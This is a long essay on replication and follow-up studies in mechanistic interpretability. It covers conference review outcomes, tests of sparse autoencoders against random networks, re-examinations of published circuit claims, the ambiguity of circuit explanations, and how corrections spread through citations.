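ICLR makes it easier to look at papers it did not accept. During reviewing for the 2025 conference, the researcher Alice Rigg skimmed about 4,000 titles and compiled a public spreadsheet of more than 120 submissions, most of them on interpretability, with their review scores. Reviewers that year could give scores of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, where 5 meant just below the acceptance threshold and 6 meant just above it.

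The list includes Wu and colleagues' paper and two other follow-up papers that ICLR accepted. Variengien and Winsor's *Look Before You Leap* examines how models find a requested item in a longer text, such as the name of a character in a story. It analyses 18 open models, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on a purpose-built collection of tasks from six domains. Makelov and colleagues' *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2025) returns to the names task to test SAEs. Because researchers already knew a lot about how the model performs this task, they could compare SAE features with features built from that knowledge. Recent kinds of SAE did about as well.

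Three other submissions on the list later appeared elsewhere. *A is for Absorption*, by David Chanin and colleagues, describes a fault in SAEs that they call absorption, in which a feature that seems to represent a concept stays inactive on some examples of it. The paper later appeared in *NeurIPS 2026 Interpretability Papers*, a reading list of papers accepted by NeurIPS. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, by O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, proves that the simple encoder in a standard SAE cannot always find the right features, even when a better method could. ICML published it in 2025. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, by Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, uses SAEs to extend earlier findings on how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. They resubmitted it under a new OpenReview number.

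| Paper | What it followed up | Scores at ICLR 2025 | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Two accounts of group operations | 5, 6, 8 | 6.3 | Accepted |
| Variengien and Winsor | How models retrieve information | 8, 6, 5, 6 | 6.3 | Accepted |
| Makelov and colleagues | SAEs, tested on the names task | 8, 6, 5, 3 | 5.5 | Accepted |
| *A is for Absorption* | The reliability of SAE features | 8, 3, 8, 6 | 6.3 | Later at NeurIPS |
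| Kharlapenko and colleagues | How models learn from examples in a prompt | 3, 8, 6, 6 | 5.8 | Submitted again |
| O'Neill and colleagues | The standard SAE encoder | 6, 3, 5 | 4.7 | Later at ICML |

A paper that later appears at another main conference cannot have been in ICLR's proceedings, but it may have been withdrawn from ICLR rather than rejected. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Statistics* lists 2,993 withdrawn submissions and 4,911 rejected ones. Many authors withdraw because they have seen poor reviews and expect rejection.

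The scores do not separate the two halves of the table well. *A is for Absorption* and the paper by Kharlapenko and colleagues both had higher averages than the paper by Makelov and colleagues. Rigg probably copied the scores before reviewers had finished changing them, so the final order could have been different. Area chairs also do not go by final scores alone. Accepted posters averaged 6.2 that year, but one got in with 3.7, and at least one paper with 7.5 was rejected.

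All three papers in the lower half of the table did more than check earlier work. O'Neill and colleagues provided a proof, Chanin and colleagues identified and named a new kind of failure, and Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted a method to a harder problem. A lack of new material therefore probably doesn't explain their trouble at ICLR. Their later success elsewhere could reflect the role of chance in review, but the authors could also have fixed real faults in between. Comparing the submitted and published versions would help distinguish between these explanations, since luck is the better one if the experiments hardly changed.

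Each of the three papers received at least one score of 3. A reviewer can give a 3 because they think the work has been done before or because they think its experiments do not support its claims. Only the first objection would support the complaint that reviewers undervalue follow-up work. The ICLR reviewer who improved the original paper on the names circuit raised the second objection.

Rigg's own notes mix criticism of the work with remarks about fashion. Rigg wrote that a paper on why transformers struggle to learn to search was "still toy and not generalizable", that it should say more about related work, and that "circuit analysis is so 2023". The first remark is about evidence, the second is about credit for earlier ideas, and the third is about fashion. More experiments and a better discussion of the literature could answer the first two, but revising the paper could not answer the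 third. Rigg thought another paper, on the computational difficulty of finding circuits, "looks great if only we had this last year".

These are informal notes by one enthusiast who was choosing what to read, not which papers to accept. But they suggest a problem that is particularly bad for careful follow-up work in a fast-moving field. A team can check a claim only after someone publishes it, and by the time the check is finished, readers may have moved on to another method.

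Rigg and the reviewers did not always value the same things. Rigg gave one of the highest ratings on the list, 2.9 out of 3, to a paper on the part of a model's activations that SAEs fail to explain. Rigg thought the methods were nothing special but that the authors had "nailed the novelty and relevance". ICLR's reviewers gave the same paper 3, 5, 3 and 3.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* was the submission closest to a plain extension. Earlier researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on other parts of language models, and this team showed that the technique also works on attention layer outputs, in several families of models with up to 2 billion parameters. The project began as a two-week replication exercise and became a workshop paper. The version submitted to ICLR scored 6, 6 and 3. Its average of 5 was just below the average for all submissions, so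 these reviewers saw it as an ordinary paper rather than one that didn't belong at the conference.

### What accepted papers added

Most follow-up papers accepted by the main venues re-examine earlier work and also contribute something else. Wu and colleagues supplied a proof, Shi and colleagues a set of tests and software, Variengien and Winsor a collection of tasks, and Makelov and colleagues a way of evaluating SAEs. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (ICML 2025) proposes axioms that any good explanation of a network should satisfy, then applies them to a well-known analysis of how a small transformer learned clock-face addition and to a new model trained on logic problems.

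*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, ICLR 2026) addresses how to tell whether two networks work in the same way, a question that every extension to a second model raises. Tigges and colleagues found that two circuits can use different heads and still carry out the same procedure. Sun and Toneva define two explanations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and give an algorithm for estimating this. Their theory could make later extensions easier to interpret, but it is a different kind of contribution from an extension itself.

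Sometimes a follow-up paper has to add something new in order to check earlier work. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers can't measure what fraction of them a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, on the ICML 2026 site, uses artificial data whose true features are known. Three of four leading types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A researcher who saw only the second figure would have thought the SAEs were working fairly well. Reviewers who ask for such a benchmark are asking for more than novelty, because it provides better evidence.

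Other accepted papers added little except a careful comparison. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features help with probing, which means training a simple classifier to detect a concept from a model's activations. The features sometimes beat standard methods on a single dataset, but adding them to the standard methods brought no consistent improvement. SAEs also seemed promising for jobs such as spotting poor-quality datasets, but the team then got similar results with simpler tools. ICML accepted the paper, although its results were largely negative and it introduced no better SAE.

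ICLR did much the same in 2026 with *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Researchers often judge an SAE by how well a language model can explain its features. The team trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, these SAEs scored similarly to SAEs trained on trained models. A high average score therefore doesn't guarantee that the features reflect anything the model has learned.

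Both papers challenged a method that a large part of the field was using, and the second used a random control simple enough for a reader to grasp the problem in a minute. Their acceptance suggests that a main venue will take a paper that refutes a method without offering a fix, if the method is popular enough. This supports the defenders of current standards, but it is less reassuring for researchers whose careful test concerns a circuit that few people use or confirms the original result.

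All of these accepted papers do more than repeat one study and confirm it. Even Tigges and colleagues, who mostly confirmed earlier results, did so across many models and hundreds of billions of tokens of training. Independent replications of a single paper are more common at TMLR and in the reproducibility challenge.

### Papers missing from the record

Most published follow-up studies could include a new method, theory or benchmark even if reviewers don't demand one, because researchers choose which studies to submit. Suppose researchers complete 100 plain replications and 100 follow-up studies with a new method. They expect reviewers to dislike plain replications, so they submit only 12 of them, along with 80 of the others. If reviewers treat both kinds alike and accept a quarter of each, the conference will publish 3 plain replications and 20 studies with a new method, which would look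 like a strong reviewer preference to anyone reading the proceedings.

The authors' expectations may come from experience with earlier reviewers. If so, the prejudice was once real, and it still affects what people submit even if reviewers have since changed their minds. Readers cannot tell from published papers whether the expectations began this way.

Revision can also hide replication work. If reviewers reject a replication and its authors add a benchmark before resubmitting, the published paper will look as though it was always about the benchmark. Readers can compare the versions in ICLR's public record, but much of this history isn't public at NeurIPS. The papers discussed here are also the ones that people noticed. Rigg searched for particular keywords and marked the titles that seemed exciting, a method likely to miss dull but sound replications.

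Some follow-up work never reaches a conference. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a forum post, examines the three criteria that the discoverers of the names circuit used to judge it. The post gives examples in which each criterion's mathematical definition leads to odd results, even though the criterion sounds sensible in words. Shi and colleagues dealt with closely related problems in their NeurIPS paper. A search of OpenReview would find their paper but not the post, and it would not show whether the post's authors had considered submitting it, expected a rejection, or were content to publish on a forum.

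## What replications of interpretability findings have shown

Researchers who repeat an interpretability study mostly find the effect that the original team reported, but they also tend to find that it depends more on the model, the wording of the prompts or the subject matter than the original paper suggested. Follow-up studies that check whether a method would also produce a convincing explanation of a network that has learned nothing have raised more serious doubts about the field.

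### Explanations of random networks

A saliency map highlights the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision, such as the outline of a bird. People who use these maps assume that they reflect what the classifier has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (NeurIPS 2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this assumption by replacing a trained classifier's weights (its adjustable numbers) with random ones and redrawing the maps. The new classifier could no longer recognise anything, so its maps should have looked very different. Some methods did produce very different maps, but others, such as guided backpropagation, still showed the bird's outline, probably because they pick out edges whatever the classifier has learned.

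*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists similar results for probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so a few matched by chance. Some false findings in interpretability arise the same way and can be prevented with the same correction. Other cases are harder because the effect is far too large to be a coincidence but also appears in a random network.

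The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on the trained network and again on B copies with random weights. If k of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 copies can give a p-value as low as 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold, so the test need not take much compute.

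*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to three probing experiments. One used BERT, an early language model from Google, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At every layer of the trained model, simple classifiers could tell positive sentences from negative ones much better than chance. But the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 random copies at any layer. A random network passes on information about which words it received, so a classifier can learn that "awful" suggests a negative review. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might have confirmed it there.

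When the classifiers had to identify parts of speech instead, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The last experiment tested Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's well-known claim that language models represent geography. A probe on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It explained about 45% of the variation using only the embeddings, the numbers that stand for each token before the first layer. The embeddings are learned in training, so this result isn't an artefact. Random layers on top of the same embeddings reduced the figure to about 38%. The trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end of the network they were clearly better than random ones. The claim about geography therefore held, but the layers contributed much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

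Comparisons with random networks have raised more doubts about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2023, Anthropic researchers had a language model describe SAE features and reported that the descriptions' scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Thomas Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on much larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several random versions of each, some of which kept the trained embeddings.

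To score a description, Heap and colleagues gave a language model passages with certain tokens marked and asked it to judge, using only the description, whether the feature was active on those tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. Another version, in which a token got new random numbers every time it occurred, scored close to 0.5, so the scoring method could at least be used to detect complete noise.

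The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, which fits the result from 2023. The one-layer experiment was good evidence for the scores, but it would have been wrong to trust them in a large model on that basis.

The features from the random and trained models were different. One feature from a random model was active on "Stark", whether in Starkville, Tony Stark or the name of a lighting company, which is easy to describe and so can get a good score. A feature from the middle of the trained model was active on phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and found that the spread increased through the layers of the trained models but not the random ones. An average score does not show this difference. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

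Heap and colleagues suggest an explanation for why random networks contain describable features. Most words are rare, which gives text the kind of structure SAEs look for, and random layers may preserve or even sharpen that structure. They found some support for both possibilities in small artificial examples. An earlier study of models trained on chess games, however, found that SAEs worked considerably better on trained networks than on random ones. Useful concepts in chess need not be rare, so the problem of SAEs finding features in random networks may be worse for language.

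### Anthropic's features in another model

Much of the enthusiasm for SAEs comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in 2024 and reissued in 2026. Adly Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They reported that the features were interpretable, that many responded to one concept across several languages and in images, and that researchers could use them to steer the model. For example, the model first advised someone to walk to a nearby grocery store, but after the researchers set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum activation, it advised walking across the bridge.

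Outsiders cannot repeat this exactly because Anthropic does not release the model. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested the claims on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. It used 32 ready-made SAEs, one per layer, with about 32,000 features each, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The study is partly a replication and partly an extension, since it assumes that similar models develop similar features.

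The basic results replicated. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Its activity rose steadily across four sets of sentences, which ranged from physics and beetles to cappuccino. Prompted with "My favorite drink is", the unmodified model wrote about margaritas and mojitos, but with the feature strengthened it wrote about coffee. More abstract features also worked, including one for regret and mourning that turned a cheerful sentence about summer into a sad one.

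Other labels were misleading. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature for Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and one for exposure to hazards was active on a camera's exposure settings. A feature with a label about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

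Four other features in the same layer as the good coffee feature had similar labels, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each of the five, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases that fitted its label particularly well. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have been the most active one on its own list, but only two were. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was not active on the word "coffee" by itself, but it was active after "cup of", even when the next word was "poison".

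Steering was also hard to control. With a tennis feature at strength 1, the sport the model named as its favourite changed from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at strength 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5, tea at 6, and faulty grammar at 8. These results are weak evidence, because the published examples show only one short continuation per setting and language models choose words partly at random. The change to soccer might have been unrelated to the tennis feature.

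Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample and chose examples to illustrate problems. They argue that a method intended for safety-critical uses should not have failures that are so easy to find. That is a fair objection to claims of reliability, but their examples don't show how many labels are wrong. It is also unclear how far the failures apply to Anthropic's SAEs, the largest of which had about a thousand times as many features as each Llama SAE. A larger dictionary might have separate features for coffee and coffins. In some cases, the feature may be fine and only o4-mini's description of it wrong.

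Anthropic's researchers had expressed some of the same doubts. In their 2023 paper on a smaller model, they said that not every feature was cleanly interpretable, and in a later paper on steering, they treated feature labels as hypotheses. The replication adds specific failures that anyone can check and shows that a label is not enough to tell a good feature from a bad one.

Researchers have also tested whether retraining an SAE produces the same features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. An SAE can therefore perform well and still be poor evidence that a particular feature exists in the model.

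### True answers and copied falsehoods

Given the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", a language model can answer "Apple", which it learned in training, or copy "Google" from the prompt. In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Francesco Ortu and colleagues reported that a few attention heads largely determine which word the model produces, and that these heads strengthen or weaken the copying but have little effect on recall of the fact. To test this, they chose two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the copied word's score and multiplied the heads' attention to that word by five. The share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%.

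Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reran the main experiments with a repaired version of the original code and found a mistake in the data. Ortu and colleagues had said that they kept only prompts that the model completes correctly when it hasn't just read a false statement, but for GPT-2 small this was true of only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. After filtering the prompts properly, they reproduced the main results in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. Strengthening the two heads in GPT-2 small raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

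Ortu and colleagues claimed that factual information is located at the position of the subject, such as "iPhone". Dotsinski and colleagues found no support for this claim in Pythia 6.9B, either in their own results or in the original paper's.

They then changed the prompts. One version replaced "Redefine" with another word, and another followed the false statement with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" The table gives true answers as a share of answers that were either true or copied.

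| Prompt for GPT-2 small | Model unchanged | Two heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with "Review" | 2% | 31% |
| Begins with "Redefine" | 5% | 46% |
| Begins with "Validate" | 6% | 50% |
| Begins with "Redefine", ends with a question | 50% | 94% |

Asking a question helped the model give the true answer about as much as altering the heads did. The model had apparently been copying mainly because the prompt repeated the same sentence almost to the end. The 94% excludes more than 1,300 of the 4,329 answers in that condition, which were neither true nor copied, so it is less impressive than it looks.

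The topics of the prompts mattered just as much. Over half of the original prompts were about cars or computers, and most of these asked which company makes a product whose name contains the answer, such as the Honda Aviator or the Nintendo DS Lite. The original 50% was an average over two very different groups of topics. With the two heads strengthened, GPT-2 small mostly gave the true answer for cars, computers, internet and telecoms, but it still mostly copied the false answer in every other category.

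Dotsinski and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which is newer than Pythia 6.9B and only slightly larger. They found one head that clearly favoured copying. Switching it off had little effect, as did strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact, and the share of true answers rose only from 15% to 22%. Either many heads in Llama share this role or the method could not find the right ones. The team measured each head's contribution by converting activations from the middle of the network into word scores as if they came from the last layer, which may be unreliable in larger models.

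Ortu and colleagues were right about GPT-2 small on their own data, but an engineer who adjusted a few attention heads to make a model more truthful would have seen little effect in Llama or on questions about films and politics.

### Attention heads across random seeds

Llama differs from GPT-2 in size, design and training data, so it is hard to tell which difference changed the result. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, began with much more similar models. The developers of Pythia have trained several of their smaller models nine times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. If a finding does not hold across models this similar, there is little reason to expect it in another company's model.

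Trott chose a very simple component, the attention head that attends mainly to the token just before the current one. Researchers already knew of such heads, which are plausibly useful to any model that predicts the next word. Trott measured what share of each head's attention went to the preceding token as the models processed ten English stories. The measurements covered nine seeds of four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training.

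The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all 36 models, after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in how strong the strongest head was at each point. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and ended with stronger ones. Their location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others, and agreement between models of different sizes was low.

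This is a confirmation, and it also helps to define what a successful replication would be. Trott distinguishes five ways in which a component might match its counterpart in another model:

- it does the same job
- it appears at the same stage of training
- it is in a similar place
- it has the same connections to other components
- its weights have a similar geometry

Two circuits can do the same thing even if their heads have different numbers. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a team that checks "layer 3, head 5" in a second model and doesn't find the reported behavior has not refuted the original finding.

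Induction heads are probably the most widely confirmed component in the field. When a token has occurred before, they help the model predict whatever followed it last time. For example, if "Anna Karenina" has already appeared in a text, they help predict "Karenina" after the next "Anna". Researchers have found them in models of many sizes, where they form at similar stages of training, sit at similar relative depths, and work together with a head that attends to the preceding token.

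Trott's study is narrow. All the models had the same training data and were less than a tenth the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Trott also measured only where the heads directed their attention, not how disabling them affects the model's predictions. He presents the study as an easy test that the field should pass before attempting harder ones. Still, his result agrees with that of Tigges and colleagues, who followed much more complicated circuits through training and also found that the timing and the procedure were more stable than the individual heads.

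### Several explanations of one behaviour

Two teams can study the same network and publish different explanations without either making a mistake. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed how easily this happens in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate circuit.

The main example is a network that learned XOR, which takes two inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and output 1 if either is true. An explanation should establish which method the network uses and which neurons carry it out.

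Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They removed every possible combination of neurons and connections, tested what was left, and found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Then they tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical operations. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. It computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "on", but AND if the threshold is 0.7. Some interpretations didn't fit the neurons in the next layer, but an average of about 536 per circuit did, or more than 45,000 in total.

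The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and searching the network for each. They used a stricter test, in which changing a step of the algorithm must have the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways in total to match them to the network.

The totals are large partly because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Many readers would regard some of these as versions of one explanation. But the two algorithms describe different computations, and the tests could not distinguish between them.

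When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can count the circuits in a language model, and a model that has to do thousands of tasks may have less room for alternative circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such models, but think that anyone who believes the problem of multiple interpretations disappears should have to show why.

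One source of the ambiguity is duplication. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal case in which two components, A and B, each copy the same input, and the output is on if either component is on. A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. Switching off either one alone doesn't change the output, so one team may conclude that A does nothing and another that B does nothing.

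Researchers can settle the matter with a different experiment, in which they force A on while the input is off. The output comes on, which would not happen if the circuit contained only B. The same experiment on B rules out A alone, so only the explanation with both components is left. Real language models also contain this kind of backup, and other components sometimes compensate when researchers disable one. A follow-up study that uses a new kind of intervention can therefore rule out explanations that repeating the original experiment could not. The dispute over group operations, in which explanations based on matrices and on cosets predicted many of the same measurements, took a similar course.

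Some researchers accept having several explanations because they consider an explanation good enough if people can use it to predict or control the model. Physicists likewise accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities. This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree about new situations, but two explanations that fit the original prompts equally well may give different predictions for other prompts. A researcher who has published only one of them will not know which predictions to trust.

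### Which claims have held up

Claims that an effect exists in a particular model have generally replicated. For example, other researchers also found coffee features and heads that suppress copying. Claims about when a component develops, or what procedure a group of components carries out, have also held in related models. Claims about exactly which components are involved have been less stable, sometimes even between two training runs of the same model.

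The claims that fared worst treat a good score as proof that researchers have found what the model learned. Feature descriptions can score highly, probes can be accurate and circuits can reproduce a behaviour perfectly even when the explanation is wrong, incomplete or about a network that has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* therefore compared SAEs with random baselines as well as with one another. A copy of the network with random weights is easy to add to most experiments, and without one, readers have little idea what a score means.

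Follow-up work changes conclusions often enough to matter, more often by narrowing a claim than by overturning it. Someone who read only the original papers would know roughly what happens in GPT-2 small but would overestimate how much of it applies elsewhere.

These replications don't give a rate at which interpretability findings replicate, because nobody chose the replicated papers at random. Researchers pick claims that are famous, that they doubt, or that come with public code and an open model. Famous or doubted claims are probably bolder than average, while papers with public code may come from more careful teams. Published replications are also selected by their results. If reviewers prefer surprises, a study that confirms everything is less likely to be published than one that confirms the main effect but finds exceptions. Ronge and Dotsinski and their colleagues both reported the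 second kind of result.

In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published replications of 100 psychology studies from three journals chosen in advance. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. Nobody seems to have attempted anything similar in interpretability, where a team could draw fifty papers at random from one year's proceedings and commit to publishing every result.

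## How missing follow-up work affects later research

A replication that narrows a claim is useful to other researchers only if they hear about it before they build on the claim, and if the claim is specific enough to test. "These heads handle names" is too vague to test. A testable version would be "In this model, on sentences with two names, the third head recovers at least 60% of the score difference." Naming the model also makes it clear that the claim hasn't been checked in others. The original team can write the precise version, but it rarely tries enough models and prompts to find out where the claim stops holding, so finding those limits is mostly a job for follow-up studies.

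### How doubt adds up

Suppose readers give a claimed mechanism a 50% chance of being right before anyone tests it, and the usual test passes 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Nobody has measured these rates for interpretability, so the numbers are only an illustration. If the claim passes one test, Bayes' rule raises the 50% to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73%

If it also passes an independent test by a second team, confidence rises to

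(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3²) ≈ 88%

This is a modest gain for a single claim, but many conclusions depend on several claims at once. The explanation of how the model completes "Anna and Tom went to the shop" has three parts, one for each head. If the parts are independent and each has passed one test, the chance that all three are right is 0.727³, or about 38%. A second successful test of each part raises it to about 67%. An engineer who designs a monitoring tool around the whole explanation is therefore probably relying on at least one mistake if each part has passed only one test, but probably not if each has passed two.

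Failed follow-ups are informative too. Of 100 claims that have passed one test, about 73 are true and 27 are false. About 19 of the false claims would fail a second independent test, along with about 15 of the true ones. A claim that has passed once and failed once has a 43% chance of being true, so researchers should test it again before they rely on it or drop it. If nobody runs the second test, or other researchers don't hear about the result, they will keep treating all 100 claims alike.

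This assumes that the two teams' errors are independent. If both teams run the same faulty patching code, a false claim that passed the first time will pass again. Suppose the second test repeats the first result for some shared reason with probability s, and is otherwise independent. A true claim then passes both tests with probability 0.8 × (s + (1 − s) × 0.8), and a false one with probability 0.3 × (s + (1 − s) × 0.3).

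| Chance that the second test only repeats the first (s) | Confidence in one claim after two passes | Chance that all three claims are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 49% |
| 1 | 73% | 38% |

When s is one half, the three-part explanation gets only about a third of the benefit of independent testing. Interpretability researchers can easily share errors because many use the same software libraries, the same few open models and the same ready-made sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Two teams that rely on automated scores for feature descriptions can agree about features that a random network would also have produced.

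### Whether corrections reach later papers

The calculation also assumes that everybody learns the result of the second test. Citation counts give a rough idea of how many people do. *Do Replications Receive Fewer Citations?* (Coupé, Logchies and Reed, 2024) compared 428 replications in economics with the papers they re-examined. The replications averaged 3.2 citations a year, while the originals averaged 35.1 over the same years. In the median pair, the replication had 11% as many citations as the original. Distill's critique of the adversarial examples paper had an even lower share, about 2% of its target's citations, but it is a single case from another field.

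Coupé and colleagues warn against reading such citation gaps as a penalty for writing replications, because researchers tend to replicate famous papers by famous authors. Compared with more ordinary papers, such as others that cited the same original in the same year, replications received anywhere from 51% fewer citations to 227% more, depending on the comparison and the kind of average. Replications that did not fully support the original may even have been cited more than those that confirmed it. An economist may therefore lose little by writing a critique. But replications receive about one citation for every eleven to the original, so the great majority of later papers that cite an original cannot also be citing its replication.

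Sometimes there is no replication to cite. In *Position*, Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a method of turning documents into lists of numbers. The 2014 paper that introduced it has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but did so in comments scattered across several websites. Two other researchers pieced the story together in 2023.

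Psychology and economics provide better evidence on what happens after a failed replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, followed 80 papers tested in three large replication projects. Papers that failed to replicate got about 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated. (The article's phrase "16 times more per year" means 16 additional citations, not 16 times as many.) The gap did not change significantly after the replications came out. In a large sample of later papers that cited a failed finding, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

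They suspect that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. Experts who bet on the replications beforehand were good at predicting which would fail, so reviewers could probably have had the same doubts. The data cannot show whether reviewers did accept weaker evidence for interesting results, because the replication projects did not include rejected papers. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, a study of 95 psychology replications, likewise found little evidence that citations adjusted after the replications. The two studies are not fully independent, because both draw on the same psychology project.

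A failed replication can be wrong, so researchers may have good reasons to keep citing the original. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) therefore chose cases in which the replication was far stronger, with 23 to 211 times as many participants. One was ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. The share of citations of the 1998 study that were favourable went from 79% before the replication to 77% after it. In 2019, only 18% of papers citing the study also cited the replication. For the claim that making people smile makes cartoons seem funnier, the favourable share fell from 88% to 78%.

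Of the 60 papers that cited a replication and still cited the original favourably, only about half gave an argument defending the original. Most of the arguments Hardwicke and colleagues collected were that the replication had used a different method or setting. In interpretability, a follow-up nearly always differs from the original in its model, prompts or patching rule, so researchers could easily make the same argument, and sometimes they would be right.

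Later papers do sometimes cite replications. The ego depletion replication used a computer task from a 2014 study, and more than 88% of later papers citing that study also cited the replication. But only 36 papers had ever cited the 2014 study, and most of their authors were probably specialists who knew the task. If interpretability is similar, people who work on a particular circuit will know its problems, while people who mention it in an introduction or use it to justify a new tool will not. Nobody seems to have checked this by counting citations. Machine learning researchers also read preprints and often talk online, so corrections may spread faster among them than among psychologists.

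### The reception of causal scrubbing

In at least one case in interpretability, researchers who reported a negative result looked back at what became of it. In 2022 researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing, which gives a single score to a whole explanation. If an explanation says that the first head only detects which name occurs twice, then replacing the head's activation with one from any other sentence in which Tom occurs twice should not affect the answer. Researchers make every replacement the explanation permits, all at once, and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Performance drops if the explanation has left out something important.

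The team found that induction heads were more complicated than many people had described. This is consistent with the many later confirmations that such heads exist, because the standard account can be correct about that and still cover only part of what they do. The team also reported, in a forum comment, mediocre results for the names circuit in GPT-2 small.

One of the developers later reviewed the work on the same forum and called these negative results its core contribution. The results had led the developer's own team to abandon interpretability within months but, as far as the developer could tell, had little influence on anyone else. The method was a nuisance to implement, and because it made explanations look bad, researchers had little incentive to get it working. The team also failed to persuade many people that a low score meant an explanation was seriously wrong.

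Another researcher replied that people had used causal scrubbing on very small models, and reported using it to check published explanations of how networks do clock-face addition. Those explanations held up quite well. But the researcher agreed that low scores were part of the reason so few people had adopted the method.

This is one developer's impression, not a measurement, and people may have had good reasons to ignore the low scores. The remark about incentives is still worrying, because if researchers can choose their own test and reviewers like convincing explanations, a stricter test is at a disadvantage even if it is better.

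### Correction outside conferences

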